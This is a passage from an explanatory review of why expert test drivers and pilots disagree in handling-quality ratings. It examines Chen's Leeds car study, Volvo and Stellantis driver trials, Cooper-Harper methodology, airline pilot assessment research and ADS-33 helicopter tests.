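The car itself had probably changed little. MIRA also repeated an instrumented steering test on the sixth set-up after almost four months. The only noticeable difference, in how strongly the car turned when the driver moved the wheel, was about a tenth of the range across the sixteen set-ups. The sixth was the repeated set-up according to Chen's text, but a chart caption gives it as the third.

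Chen called Driver G's repeatability good because the typical difference between the driver's two ratings of the same set-up, 0.79, is small beside 3.08, the average gap between the highest and lowest ratings across the sixteen set-ups. This comparison is too generous because it sets a typical difference against an extreme one. If sixteen ratings follow a normal curve and span 3.08 points, two picked at random will differ by about 1.0 on average. Driver G's two ratings of the same set-up were therefore almost as far apart as ratings of two different set-ups.

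On these figures, about 65% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in driver G's ratings would be random error. Two drivers with identical tastes and this much random error would have a squared correlation of only about 0.13. Random error could therefore partly explain the low correlations between the Leeds drivers, which makes them weaker evidence of different tastes than they first appear.

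Chen acknowledges that one driver rating one set-up twice isn't enough to show how consistent the drivers were. The other seven may have been more consistent or less so.

### The 70 to 90% figure

*Vehicle Handling Assessment Using a Combined Subjective-Objective Approach* (Crolla, Chen and colleagues, 1998) reports that equations based on measurements accounted for 70 to 90% of the variability in the drivers' ratings. The equations were not designed to test whether the drivers agreed with each other, so this result does not show that they mostly did.

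Chen's thesis uses 46 instrument measurements of each set-up, such as the delay between a turn of the steering wheel and the car's strongest response. For each driver and each question, Chen looked for an equation that approximated the driver's ratings of the sixteen set-ups as a weighted sum of up to three measurements. If the equation accounted for less than 70% of the variance in the ratings, Chen counted it as showing no link between the measurements and the ratings.

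The lower figure, 70%, is therefore Chen's own cut-off. Between 11 and 27 of the 49 questions met it, depending on the driver, and the range of 70 to 90% covers only those questions.

Each equation also describes just one driver. Suppose x is how much quicker a car's steering is than the reference car's, and one driver's rating is always 4 + x while another's is always 4 − x. Each driver's equation would account for 100% of the variability in that driver's ratings, yet the two drivers would give opposite verdicts on every car whose steering was quicker or slower than the reference car's.

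Some of the fit may also be luck. With 46 measurements there are 15,180 possible sets of three, and each equation had to match at most sixteen ratings. Chen used the ratings to narrow down the measurements and then scored the equations on the same ratings. Crolla and colleagues say the equations passed a 95% significance test, but the usual test assumes the researcher chose the measurements in advance.

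Chen lists thirteen "best" questions, on which most drivers had a successful equation. Driver G had one on twelve of them, and those equations accounted for between 72 and 92% of the variance. But if 65% of the variance in this driver's ratings was random error, no equation could genuinely account for more than about 35%. The equations may have been fitting noise, unless the repeat test was unrepresentative or Driver G answered these questions more consistently than the others.

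The drivers did not agree on the thirteen questions either. Five of the questions concern single lane changes, and several others concern what the driver feels through the steering wheel. Different drivers' ratings on the same question followed different measurements. For example, one driver's rating of a lane change might depend on how quickly the car turned, and another's on the force needed at the wheel.

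The evidence is better that drivers agreed on the direction of the effects. When the same measurement appeared in several drivers' equations, it usually changed their ratings in the same direction. A car that turned more strongly for a given movement of the steering wheel tended to get lower ratings, probably because it was harder to control. Chen found that seven of the 46 measurements had effects that were similar in size for all the drivers and nearly always in the same direction. That pattern would be unlikely if the drivers' tastes were unrelated, so they seem to have shared some ideas about good handling while giving the most weight to different properties.

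Drivers may agree that more of a property is better in one group of cars and that less of it is better in another. *Correlation of Subjective and Objective Handling of Vehicle Behaviour* reports that all the drivers gave lower ratings to set-ups in which the car's turning motion settled more quickly. The effect reversed when the thesis left out the set-ups in which the tail tended to slide outwards. The thesis attributes this to a best value somewhere in the middle.

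Chen warns against averaging the eight drivers' ratings before looking for links with the measurements. In one analysis, the average rating was linked to the measurements on twelve questions, but on four of these, no individual driver's ratings showed any link. Chen feared that a designer who relied on the average would work on properties that mattered to nobody. Averaging may instead have cancelled some random error and revealed an opinion the drivers shared. The Leeds data include only one repeat test, which isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

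### Rating against a reference car

Crolla and colleagues concluded that rating each car against a reference car had significant merit. One advantage is that drivers can use the whole scale, not just the marks from 6 to 9, because a car can easily be worse or better than the reference. *Correlation of Subjective and Objective Handling of Vehicle Behaviour* also praises the method as simple, with "same" in the middle and equal room on either side.

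Rating a car against a reference car should also reduce constant differences between drivers. A driver who gives an absolute mark has to compare the car with their own idea of what a 7 feels like, and some drivers set a stricter standard than others. Chen's drivers had all just driven the same reference car, which may be why constant differences did not explain the Leeds disagreements. However, Chen didn't collect absolute marks from the same drivers for comparison.

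The Bureau of Indian Standards allows both methods in its draft standard. It adds that the scale can vary with the image of the vehicle, so a 7 for a sports car need not mean the same as a 7 for a family car. A relative rating avoids that problem, but a car can be better than a poor reference and still not be good enough to sell. Ratings against different reference cars also can't be compared directly.

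### Volvo's test drivers

Swedish researchers have since studied a wider range of cars. Nybacka, Backer and Drugge (2017), in *iCOMSA*, summarize a joint project of Volvo Cars and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. In related work, the group compared twelve expert drivers' ratings with measurements taken with steering robots on more than twenty vehicles.

The project studied drivers' rating tendencies, such as marking high or low, and found that *normalising* the ratings could reduce the effect of these tendencies. This is commonly done by subtracting each driver's average from that driver's ratings, then dividing by the driver's standard deviation. In the invented example, this would bring Driver 2's ratings into line with Driver 1's and leave Driver 3's disagreement unchanged.

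Normalising works best when every driver has rated the same cars. If one driver tested the five best cars and another the five worst, subtracting each driver's average from their ratings would erase a real difference between the cars. Normalised ratings also no longer show that a strict driver thinks none of the cars is good enough.

The researchers also examined how well drivers repeated their own ratings, but the final report gives no figures for repeatability or for the spread between drivers. They reported that a short "first impression" test gave almost the same results as the long standard one. Giving the drivers set manoeuvres did not clearly narrow the spread of their ratings, which suggests that the Leeds drivers did not disagree mainly because they chose their own manoeuvres.

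Nybacka and colleagues also report that test drivers seem more confident describing a car than giving it a number, and that the descriptions are probably more reliable. Drivers can disagree and still give the same score. Two drivers may both give the steering effort a 6 but want opposite changes, because one finds the wheel too heavy and the other finds it too light.

One remedy is for drivers to record whether there is too much or too little of a quality, along with the score. Engineers can then look for a preferred range in the middle. Nybacka and colleagues credit this method to a group that included Manfred Harrer of BMW. In *Steering Feel*, Harrer, Pfeffer and Johnston say that car makers still tune steering mainly by drivers' opinions because there are no reliable links between ratings and measurements.

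Preferred ranges can differ greatly between studies. One measurement in the Swedish report is how fast a car turns, in degrees per second, for every 100 degrees of steering-wheel movement. The best-rated cars had values of 28 to 32 in one of the project's data sets and 30.5 to 34 in another. The report compares these with a range of 12 to 20 from a 2002 study by King, Crolla and colleagues. The gap may partly reflect changing tastes, since the Swedish researchers expect drivers' judgements to shift over time, but the cars and drivers also differed.

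The project mainly produced a method for predicting how test drivers will rate a new car. A computer program first arranges cars on a two-dimensional map according to 17 measurements of their steering, so that similar cars lie close together. This step doesn't use drivers' ratings. The researchers then label each car with the words expert drivers used to describe it, and a second program estimates ratings across the map from the ratings of the cars already there. Engineers can use simulated measurements to place a new design on the map before the car is built.

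The map gives each position a single predicted rating, not one for each driver. A car that half the drivers would love and half would dislike could therefore get the same prediction as a car they all find mediocre.

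## Do skill, role and tolerance of risk explain the differences?

Skill and role can both affect an expert's rating, and a few cases show how, but it is much less clear how much of the disagreement they explain. Most studies that compare different kinds of expert had fewer than twenty raters, and those that address danger did not measure how much risk their raters would accept.

Differences in training or background can affect ratings by changing what raters notice or what they value. A test driver who doesn't notice that a car responds late to the steering wheel won't mark it down for that, and neither will one who notices the delay but doesn't mind it. Pointing out the delay might change the first driver's mark but probably wouldn't change the second's. Skill can also change how hard the vehicle is to control. A novice and a veteran may notice the same faults and want the same things from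 an aircraft, yet report different amounts of effort because the novice had to work harder.

### Whose skill counts?

Cooper and Harper generally wanted pilots to judge an aircraft by their own skill and training. To find out how much skill matters, experimenters should compare ratings from pilots with different but representative levels of experience. Under this rule, a difference between a veteran's rating and a newcomer's is a finding about the aircraft, not a mistake by either pilot. Early versions of the revised scale mentioned skill in the descriptions of ratings 8 and 9. Cooper and Harper replaced the word with phrases about workload and left skill to be addressed in planning the whole test programme.

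As an exception, experimenters sometimes ask a test pilot to rate an aircraft for the least skilled and least trained of the operational pilots who will fly it.

The two instructions can produce opposite verdicts. Suppose an aircraft's nose wanders on the landing approach, but a test pilot corrects it almost without thinking and touches down inside the small rectangle every time. Judging by their own skill, the test pilot would rate the aircraft a 3, meaning it needs no improvement. If asked to judge for the weakest pilot in the squadron, the test pilot may expect that person to miss even the large rectangle, however hard they work, and so rate the aircraft a 7, meaning it has major faults that require improvement. The test pilot's experience of the aircraft and idea of a good landing are the same in both cases. If two pilots give these ratings and nobody records which instruction each followed,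 they will seem to disagree badly about the aircraft.

Raters who judge handling on someone else's behalf are also partly guessing about that person, as Taylor and Iliff's pilots were when they rated a light aeroplane for beginners.

### Three pilots on a helicopter slalom

Pausder and Gerdes (1982), in *The Effects of Pilot Stress Factors on Handling Quality Assessments*, describe a joint American and German trial that shows how experience might affect ratings. Three pilots flew two types of helicopter, the BO 105 and the slower-rolling UH-1D, through low-level slalom courses at 60 knots (about 110 km/h). On the hardest course, they flew at 30 feet around two real ten-metre obstacles, returning to the centre line between them. All three had considerable flight-test experience, but one had less helicopter experience than the others and had spent little time in the BO 105.

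The pilots gave an overall Cooper-Harper rating and also rated their stress, which Pausder and Gerdes define as the physical and mental pressure from the workload. The least experienced pilot gave higher stress ratings than the other two. The lowest stress ratings came from the pilot who had flown the hardest course most often.

The pilots' comments suggest why. In a BO 105, rolling also tends to pitch the nose up or down. Engineers call this *coupling*, and it makes it difficult to hold a constant height. The most experienced pilot said the coupling was present but controllable. The least experienced pilot considered the coupling and the height control the most pronounced problem with the BO 105's type of rotor. Both had noticed the same fault, so perception doesn't explain the difference. Pausder and Gerdes think the main reason was training, since pilots learn to compensate for the coupling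 with their control movements.

The explanation is plausible, but three pilots are too few to establish it. Each came from a different organisation (NASA, the German aerospace research establishment and the German forces' flight test centre), so the effect of experience can't be separated from the habits of each pilot's workplace. Stress is also only part of what a Cooper-Harper rating covers. Weather affected the ratings as well. Pausder and Gerdes discarded one pilot's ratings from a gusty day because the pilot complained of high stress from coping with the gusts. Those ratings were a point worse than the same pilot's ratings for similar runs in smooth air, so two equally skilled pilots who flew on different days could have differed by that much because of the weather.

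Raters with more flying experience don't always rate handling differently from those with less, as Taylor and Iliff's engineers showed. Experience also doesn't always make the task easier, as trained pilots found with Milz and colleagues' single-stick controls.

### Expert and ordinary drivers

Car makers use trained drivers to judge cars that mostly untrained people will buy. The thesis *Correlation of Subjective and Objective Handling of Vehicle Behaviour* gives the usual reasons. A car's appearance may influence ordinary drivers, and driving takes up more of their attention, which leaves less for the subtler points of handling. Both reasons concern perception, but the thesis also cites a researcher named Matsushita, who raised the concern that trained drivers may be highly skilled and good assessors but still prefer different handling from normal drivers.

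One early comparison suggests that skill affects the handling a driver prefers. Weir and DiMarco (1978), in *Correlation and Evaluation of Driver/Vehicle Directional Handling Data*, looked for the steering behaviour that makes a passenger car satisfactory. They described each car by its steering gain, which is how fast the car turns for a given movement of the steering wheel, and by a time constant, which measures how long the turn takes to build up. According to the Leeds thesis, their work included sixteen ordinary drivers and one expert, and the expert preferred a more responsive car.

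According to the thesis, a direct comparison is invalid because the expert's data came from different conditions. Even under the same conditions, one person couldn't show what experts in general prefer. The thesis adds that Weir and DiMarco's preferred values may no longer apply, since they came from American cars of the 1970s.

If the difference is real, skill could explain it rather than taste. A car that turns sharply is easier to like if you never turn the wheel too far, and ordinary drivers might come to prefer the same car after some practice. To find out, researchers would have to test ordinary drivers before and after training, alongside several experts in the same cars.

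Bergman (1973), in *Measurement and Subjective Evaluation of Vehicle Handling*, introduced a method for measuring how well an evaluator can appraise a car's ease of control. Bergman had already decided that ease of control was the most important handling quality, ahead of the level of performance. An evaluator who cared more about performance might therefore perceive everything correctly and still look like a poor judge. This makes the method's expertise score a doubtful reason to give one rater's opinion more weight than another's.

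### An airline pilot with two standards

A single expert can also apply different standards in different roles. Cooper and Harper describe a test programme on the landing approach of a commercial transport aircraft, for which the experimenters had carefully defined the aircraft's role and mission. After the results had been reported, one evaluation pilot, who worked for an airline, remarked that the airline would not accept any aircraft rated worse than 4½ for the landing approach. Yet in the tests this pilot had rated some aircraft 5 and 6, which on the scale means that they have faults but are still acceptable for the job.

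The aircraft and the pilot's perception of it had not changed. As an evaluator, the pilot was deciding whether someone could fly the approach precisely enough with a tolerable workload. Cooper and Harper explain that in the later remark the pilot was speaking for the airline's management. An airline must also consider value for money, so it may turn down an aircraft that its pilots could manage.

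Other buyers could set a different limit. Cooper and Harper imagine one who buys nothing rated worse than 3½, and another who settles for a 6 because no better aircraft is available. A buyer might even accept a 7 or 8 if the rating applied only to a rare failure. Cooper and Harper wanted pilots to rate the aircraft strictly for its mission, so that the buyer could weigh quality against cost afterwards.

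This is the clearest case of role changing a verdict, because everything else stayed the same, though it doesn't show how often this happens. It also shows that we can't compare two experts' answers by the word "acceptable" alone, because one may mean "I could do the job with this" and the other "we should buy it".

### Examiners, captains and first officers

At airlines, first officers fly under captains, and flight examiners are captains who also assess other pilots. Mavin, Roth and Dekker (2013), in *Understanding variance in pilot performance ratings*, asked 92 airline pilots of different ranks to assess videos of poor, average and good performances by crews in a simulator. The pilots scored each performance from 1 to 5 on six criteria, and the scores varied considerably between examiners, captains and first officers. These pilots were judging how well other people flew, which is closer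 to judging a recorded trajectory than to rating an aircraft they had just flown.

*Should we pursue inter-rater reliability or diversity?* (Weber, Roth and colleagues, 2013) describes an example from the same group's earlier research. Of the raters who watched one of three videos, all the first officers passed the captain shown in it, all the examiners failed that captain, and the captains were split. Some scores on individual criteria differed by as much as 2.5 points on the five-point scale.

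A study with a different video did not find that examiners were stricter, which counts against the idea that they are strict because finding faults is their job. Roth, Mavin and Munro (2014), in *Good reasons for high variability (low inter-rater reliability) in performance assessment*, had eighteen pilots from one airline, six of each rank, work in pairs. Both members of a pair had the same rank, so that neither would defer to a superior. The pairs could replay the video as often as they liked and had to agree on every score.

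In the video, a crew abandons a landing in bad weather with little fuel to spare. The captain wants to try again before flying to the alternate airport. The first officer, who is flying, wants to go straight to the alternate because there is a headwind on the way and the weather at that airport is marginal. They eventually divert.

At this airline, a pilot had to repeat the assessment after a single score of 1 or three scores of 2. Two of the three captain pairs failed the captain in the video. All the examiner and first-officer pairs gave a pass, although one pair of each rank came close to a fail, with two scores of 2. The examiners were therefore more lenient than most of the captains this time. Examiners and captains did not differ significantly in age, flying hours or years as commercial pilots, so experience is an unlikely explanation. Chance is a better one, because if the two fails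 were spread at random among the nine pairs, both would come from the same rank one time in four.

The pairs' reasons are more informative than their ranks. Some pairs saw different things, even though everyone could replay the recording. Only one pair noticed that the first officer failed to confirm an altitude setting, and only one noticed that the first officer had asked for one altitude while the captain requested another from the control tower.

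Other pairs noticed the same thing but judged it differently. The captain's plan would have used fuel that the airline's rules required the crew to keep in reserve. One captain pair called this a fundamental breach and gave the captain a 1 for knowledge. A first-officer pair gave a 5, because the captain knew the procedure well enough to see where 80 kg could be cut from the required fuel. Several pairs with scores in between thought the captain knew the rules and was stretching them. The pairs were partly rating different things, since a person can know a rule perfectly and still propose to break it.

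The pairs also disagreed about the timing of the crew's discussion. Four pairs thought it came too late, one thought it came too early, and one thought the timing was exactly right. Two thought it came both too late and too early, because in their view the crew should have settled the matter before the approach and should not have discussed it while still climbing to a safe altitude.

Rank did seem to matter on one point. All three captain pairs thought the captain had put more than subtle pressure on the first officer to try again. Two of the three first-officer pairs heard no pressure, although Roth and colleagues point out that one might expect first officers to be the most sensitive to it. Captains may recognise a technique they have used or seen used, or first officers may be so accustomed to it that they don't notice it. With three pairs of each rank, the difference could also be chance.

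Roth and colleagues conclude that the differences are not random, because every pair had good reasons for its scores. They also built a mathematical model that predicted scores from the pairs' reasons about the captain's knowledge, and it matched the actual score for eight of the nine pairs. This shows that the scores followed from the reasons, but no pair judged the video twice, so we don't know whether a pair would give the same reasons a month later. The pairs may have noticed or missed some things by chance.

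### Test drivers in Italy and Canada

The brand and market that test drivers work for may also affect their verdicts. *Enabler Methodology to Use a Dynamic Simulator to Develop Global Vehicles* (Aleci, 2023) compared assessments in Italy and North America for the car maker Stellantis, which owns both Maserati and Jeep. Two Maserati test drivers from Modena and two Stellantis test drivers from Windsor, Ontario, drove a simulated Jeep Renegade on a moving platform. For each of seven manoeuvres they also drove two altered versions of the car, with changes to parts such as the dampers, brakes or steering. They answered 75 questions on a ten-point scale and then described each car in their own words.

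The two teams' average scores differed by 0.96 points on a typical question. Aleci gives an average "variance" of 0.8 for the Italians and 1.44 for the Canadians, apparently meaning the gap between the two teammates' scores. If so, the gaps within the teams would make the team averages differ by about 0.8 points even if region had no effect, which is only slightly less than the observed difference.

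Drivers sometimes gave similar descriptions of a car but different scores. One version of the car had softer anti-roll bars, which let the body lean more. In a slalom around cones, the teams' average scores for its sensitivity to steering were 8 and 4.5, yet all four drivers said that it was less stable than the standard car and that its rear was hard to control.

In the slalom, the drivers also differed in a way unrelated to region. In each team, one driver judged a stiffer version of the car by what would be best and safest for a non-professional, while the other seemed to prefer a quick, sporty response even if it made the car somewhat less stable. This difference resembles the one between Cooper and Harper's two instructions, but nobody had told the drivers which to follow.

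One braking test distinguished unusually clearly between what drivers could feel and what they preferred. One altered car sent 70% of its braking to the front wheels, so it stopped sooner but dipped its nose further. Another sent 70% to the rear, so it took longer to stop but dipped less. One Canadian driver couldn't feel any difference between these cars and the standard one. The other three drivers could, but disagreed about which was best. The other Canadian and one Italian ranked the car with the strongest braking highest, while the second Italian preferred the standard car because it felt more balanced.

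Only this test showed any sign of a regional difference. When Aleci asked how a Jeep ought to brake, the Canadian chose the strong braking and said one should expect that of a Jeep. Both Italians chose the standard car or a mixture of the altered ones. Daniele Manca, Maserati's chief test driver, suggested that North American cars usually have softer suspension and larger body movements, so the Canadians might find a deep dip of the nose less uncomfortable than the Italians did. But the simulator could not reproduce a long deceleration accurately, which may also be why one driver felt no difference.

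The teams also differed in other ways. The Italians had six to eight years of experience, much of it in real prototypes, and mostly tested fast luxury cars. The Canadians had two or three years, almost all of it in the simulator, and had tested Jeeps. Any of these could have caused a difference between the teams.

Aleci concludes that the drivers' sensitivity to changes in the car mattered most, followed by how they balanced the brand's character against the customer's safety, and then by their personal taste. Because the study used only four drivers, this order is a reasonable guess that needs a larger test. Aleci found no convincing evidence that region was the main cause, and recommends using more drivers from both regions.

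Car makers may still be right to tune cars differently for different markets. In 2017 Manca's team compared competitors' cars sold in both North America and Europe and found that most had the same settings. The one exception came standard with a comfort package in North America and a sport package in Europe. That difference reflects what the manufacturer expected customers to want, and is weak evidence of whether test drivers from the two regions would judge the same car differently.

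### Tolerance of risk

A cautious pilot might rate an aircraft as worse than a bold pilot would, even if both flew equally well. Cooper and Harper say that safety margins, and the consequences of exceeding them, affect how much effort and attention a pilot applies. A pilot who wants to stay well above a minimum speed will watch the speed more closely and correct it more often, and this extra work could worsen the rating from 4 to 5.

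Cooper and Harper tried to keep pilots' judgements about the likelihood of failures and rare conditions out of the ratings. Unless instructed otherwise, a pilot who rates an aircraft with a failed system should assume that the failure lasts for the whole task and ignore how likely it is. They also preferred separate ratings for rare conditions such as severe turbulence, so that pilots would not have to take their likelihood into account. Someone still has to consider that likelihood, and Cooper and Harper wanted to decide in advance who would. These rules remove disagreements about how much a rare danger should count, but pilots can still choose different safety margins as they fly.

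The closest evidence comes from Weber and colleagues, who studied three pairs of airline captains. Roth and colleagues probably studied the same captains, since both papers describe six captains in three pairs, with two pairs failing the captain in the low-fuel video.

In a second video, a captain abandons a landing in rain and starts to turn right, and the first officer immediately says to turn left. There is high ground near the airport, and the airline's pilots all knew of a crash there after a wrong turn. All three pairs noticed the mistake, but they scored the captain's situational awareness (knowing what is going on and what will happen next) as 1, 2 and 3.

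The pair that gave a 1 thought that not knowing which way to turn so close to high ground was enough to fail the captain. The pair that gave a 3 also mentioned the high ground, but thought that both pilots had known roughly what to do and had done it badly. Both pairs saw the same mistake and knew of the danger, but they gave the danger very different weight.

This could be a difference in tolerance of risk, or the pairs may have disagreed about how great the danger was. Suppose one assessor puts the chance that such a mistake ends in a crash at 1 in 1,000, and another puts it at 1 in 100,000. If both would fail a pilot for any chance above 1 in 10,000, they will give opposite verdicts even though their tolerance is the same.

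Leniency can also come from a wish to be fair. The pair that gave a 3 for the wrong turn thought the captain in the low-fuel video was pushing the risk a bit too far. They still gave a satisfactory score for situational awareness because they couldn't tell what the captain intended and felt they should give him or her the benefit of the doubt.

Weber and colleagues wanted to know the captains' reasons, and did not measure their tolerance of risk or ask them to estimate the danger. A study would need both measurements, from many more than six captains, to show that tolerance of risk explains such verdicts. A study of handling ratings would also need the raters to fly or drive the vehicle, because someone who accepts a risk while watching a video may not accept it at the controls.

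## Does an exact task definition remove the disagreement?

An exact task definition removes some of the disagreement between pilots, but test pilots who fly the same written task in the same aircraft can still give ratings that differ by three points or more. Cooper and Harper were more hopeful in 1969, writing that large disagreements between pilots' ratings usually come from incomplete planning of the evaluation. They relied on long experience and gave no figures, so later trials are the best test of their claim.

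### What pilots and engineers should agree beforehand

The engineers and the pilot first have to agree on the mission, meaning what the pilot must accomplish with the aircraft and under what conditions. Cooper and Harper thought this description probably did more than anything else to make ratings objective. The conditions alone can reverse a rating. McDonnell (1968), in *Pilot Rating Techniques for the Estimation and Evaluation of Handling Qualities*, compares a hovering helicopter with a lunar landing vehicle that responds to the controls in essentially the same way. Pilots often rate the helicopter poor in gusty air but the lunar vehicle good, because the lunar vehicle encounters no gusts.

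Raters also have to know what the rating covers. A pilot can rate one manoeuvre, a phase such as the landing approach, or a whole flight. Cooper and Harper expected the rating of a whole phase to be weighted towards its worst part. Two pilots who agree completely about an aircraft could therefore give it a 3 and a 6 if one rates the final turn towards the runway and the other rates the entire approach.

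Finally, the pilot and engineer need to settle how far the pilot should extrapolate beyond what happened in the test. Engineers usually test a fighter in daylight and calm air, without enemy fire. One pilot may rate only that flight, while another allows for combat at night in rough air. Cooper and Harper accepted either approach, as long as the pilot and engineer chose it at the start. For simulators, they also suggested a confidence grade from A to C, with C for a simulation so incomplete that the pilot had to imagine part of the task.

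Bailey and colleagues are stricter, saying that ratings are most repeatable when pilots don't extrapolate at all. But they also quote Harper and Cooper's question about who will extrapolate if the pilot doesn't. An engineer can estimate how often a failure will happen, but a pilot who has landed in storms can probably judge better what a calm simulation leaves out.

### The offset landing

If the instruction is only to land precisely, each pilot has to decide what counts as precise. Bailey and colleagues recommend numerical limits instead, and one of their examples is the offset landing. The pilot flies towards the runway on a line parallel to its centre but 250 or 300 feet to one side (they give both figures). At 200 feet above the ground, the pilot sidesteps to the centreline and lands. The pilot has about 17 seconds to do this at a typical descent rate of 700 feet a minute.

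| | Desired performance | Adequate performance |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown point, past the start of the runway | 1,000 to 1,500 ft | 750 to 2,250 ft |
| Distance from the centreline | Within 10 ft | Within 27 ft |
| Rate of descent at touchdown | Under 4 ft per second | Under 7 ft per second |
| Other | No pilot-induced oscillation | |

Suppose a pilot regularly touches down 1,400 feet along the runway but 15 feet left of the centreline. This is adequate performance, so the best rating the pilot can give is a 5. Without the limits, one pilot might think 15 feet is close enough for a 3 and another might disagree.

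*Pilot-induced oscillation* is a swinging motion that the pilot's own corrections sustain. The table's last row does not allow it, even when the aircraft lands within the other limits.

Bailey and colleagues say that limits should matter to the real mission and concern things the pilot can see and control. The limits should also be strict enough to make the pilot work hard, which often requires limiting time as well as distance. In aerial refuelling, for example, a pilot whose aircraft handles badly may creep towards the tanker to stay in control. If the experimenters don't set a closing speed, the fault may never appear.

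The sidestep in the offset landing forces pilots to use the controls actively, but they can still choose how sharply to make it. A gentle sidestep may hide a fault that a sharp one would reveal. Bailey and colleagues say that a briefing alone is not usually enough to make pilots fly alike. Engineers who want ratings to agree should tell pilots what rates and accelerations to use, and build the test so that pilots have to follow them.

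They recommend an exact task definition mainly for the final check of a design. During development they want pilots to try different techniques, because the resulting spread of ratings can reveal a hidden fault. Close agreement is therefore not always a good sign, since every pilot may have flown too gently to find the fault.

### Which pilots, and how many

The evaluation pilots should have experience of the task and represent the people who will fly the aircraft. Bailey and colleagues also want an expert pilot to try out the task, limits and briefing beforehand and take no part in the formal ratings. The same engineers should brief every pilot and go through the definitions of words such as "compensation". Cooper and Harper originally printed these definitions on the back of their scale, but the back has since dropped out of use. New evaluators need extra training because they tend to blame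 themselves for problems the aircraft caused.

Most programmes can't afford enough test pilots to obtain statistically significant results. Bailey and colleagues suggest measuring big differences instead, and think using fewer pilots often produces better results. Their evidence is a 1963 experiment by Kidd and Bull, in which a few pilots who spent longer on each evaluation gave ratings centred on the same value as those of a larger group who spent less time. The larger group's comments were less consistent and less useful. This supports using a small panel to find the typical rating, but a small panel gives a poor idea of how widely pilots in general disagree.

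Pilots should normally rate aircraft without knowing what the engineers have changed. They typically fly one practice run and two recorded runs, and can ask for a third recorded run if the first two went differently. Experimenters usually repeat 10 to 20% of the test conditions without telling the pilots, to check whether each pilot's ratings are consistent.

Pilots should comment during the flight or immediately after it, using a card of questions so that they cover everything. Cooper and Harper wanted these comments because comments can show whether a pilot's objection concerned the mission, a flaw in the experiment or a misunderstanding of the task. Bailey and colleagues consider the comments more important than the rating, which they treat as shorthand.

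### Five test pilots and a transport helicopter

Military helicopter testing has gone furthest in standardising tasks. The US Army's design standard ADS-33, *Handling Qualities Requirements for Military Rotorcraft* (2000), includes *mission task elements*, which are standard manoeuvres with written limits for desired and adequate performance. The Army adopted the standard's first version in 1987 and has made four major revisions, according to *Flight Test Assessment of the Break Turn and High-Speed Acceleration/Deceleration Mission Task Elements* (2019). The manoeuvres now cover scouting, attack, utility and cargo flights.

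*Evaluation of ADS-33E Cargo Helicopter Requirements Using a CH-53G* (Hoefinger, Blanken and Strecker, 2006) describes a trial of the cargo manoeuvres with a large German transport helicopter. Four of the five test pilots came from a German military test centre and one from NASA. All were experienced, though some had flown the CH-53G much more than others. Each pilot practised a manoeuvre until they could fly it consistently, flew it three times for the record, landed, filled in a questionnaire and gave a rating. Cameras on the ground tracked the helicopter's position to within about 10 centimetres.

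On six of the thirteen manoeuvres, all five ratings were within one point of each other. The table shows the other seven.

| Manoeuvre | Ratings | Main reasons for the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate from a hover, then stop | 3 to 5 | One pilot underestimated their own accuracy |
| Climb and descend vertically | 2 to 5 | Different techniques; forward drift hard to see |
| Slalom | 3 to 6 | One pilot found the workload extensive and the controls heavy |
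| Land on a slope | 3 to 8 | Different concern about running out of control |
| Land on a mark | 3 to 6 | Tight time limit; performance limits not marked on the ground |
| Hover with a hanging load | 2 to 4 | Generous time limit |
| Climb and descend with a hanging load | 3 to 5 | One pilot had gusty wind; forward drift hard to see |

(Hoefinger and colleagues print the slope-landing range as 2 to 8, but they also call it a five-point spread, and the lowest rating they describe is a 3.)

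The pilot who gave a 2 treated the vertical manoeuvre as a task for one control, the lever that makes the helicopter climb or descend. The pilot who gave a 5 noticed the helicopter drifting forwards and used the stick to correct it. In the recordings, these corrections appear to have made the drift worse. Hoefinger and colleagues don't consider the three-point gap inconsistent, because the two pilots flew differently and so had different workloads.

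The slope landing was harder to explain. The ground sloped at 8.9 degrees, close to the helicopter's 10-degree limit, and the pilot had almost no sideways control left when the downhill wheels touched. Two pilots focused heavily on this shrinking control margin and gave the worst ratings. The other three mentioned it but worried about it less. One of the two who gave the worst ratings sat beside the others as co-pilot and was surprised at how easily they approached the task.

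Part of the gap may have come from an unclear task. The pilot who gave the 3 said that little compensation was needed except while balancing with one wheel on the ground, and seems to have left that moment out of the rating. The researchers could not confirm this with the pilot. The rest of the gap looks more like a difference in how the pilots viewed the danger, which a better task description might not have changed.

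Höfinger, Blanken and Strecker, in the companion paper *Evaluation of Aeronautical Design Standard-33E Cargo Mission Requirements*, describe the pilots' agreement as generally good. They attribute the large disagreements mainly to visual cues on the courses and to differences in how the pilots used the controls and in their backgrounds. Of these causes, the visual cues would have been the easiest to fix with better planning.

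### The words on the scale

Pilots who agree about the task may still understand the scale's words differently. Cooper and Harper found that some words in an earlier draft of the scale had different connotations in the United States, England and France. To study this problem, McDonnell gave about 65 professionals 64 phrases, such as "controllable with definitely inadequate precision". They imagined each phrase in a test pilot's report and marked on a line how favourable it sounded.

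People agreed closely about where "excellent" and "uncontrollable" belonged on a ten-point line, but much less about phrases in the middle, where the standard deviation reached 1.5. McDonnell then shifted and stretched each person's marks so that "excellent" and "uncontrollable" fell in the same places for everyone. This should have removed the effect of any habit of marking high, low or close to the middle. Agreement didn't improve, so the disagreement came from how people understood the phrases rather than how they used the line.

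McDonnell also used the answers to build a scale on which equal steps were meant to represent equally noticeable differences in meaning. With "excellent" at 1 and "nearly uncontrollable" at 9, "good" fell at 3.7, "fair" at 5.3, "poor" at 7.4, "bad" at 8.0 and "very bad" at 8.3. The words for bad aircraft are so close together that a pilot's choice between "poor" and "very bad" conveys little. Some of the phrases for ratings of 7 and 8 came out in the wrong order. McDonnell was testing Cooper's original scale and an early version of the Cooper-Harper scale, and Cooper and Harper changed some of the wording before they published the final version.

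A simulator experiment showed that a scale's wording can affect a pilot's ratings. Two pilots rated the same simulated vehicles on both of these scales, which had the same category boundaries. One pilot gave the same rating on both scales in about two thirds of cases. The other did so in only 2 of 84 cases and differed by exactly one point in 70, nearly always giving the worse rating on the newer scale.

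McDonnell's figures imply that ambiguous wording alone would give ratings near 5 a standard deviation of about 1.3. The ratings from Taylor and Iliff's pilots had a standard deviation of about 2.0 in the middle of the scale. If the two studies were comparable, wording would account for a little under half of the variance in the pilots' ratings (1.3² is about 1.7, and 2.0² is 4). This estimate is rough because Taylor and Iliff used a different scale and their pilots had just flown the aircraft, while McDonnell's readers had only a phrase to judge.

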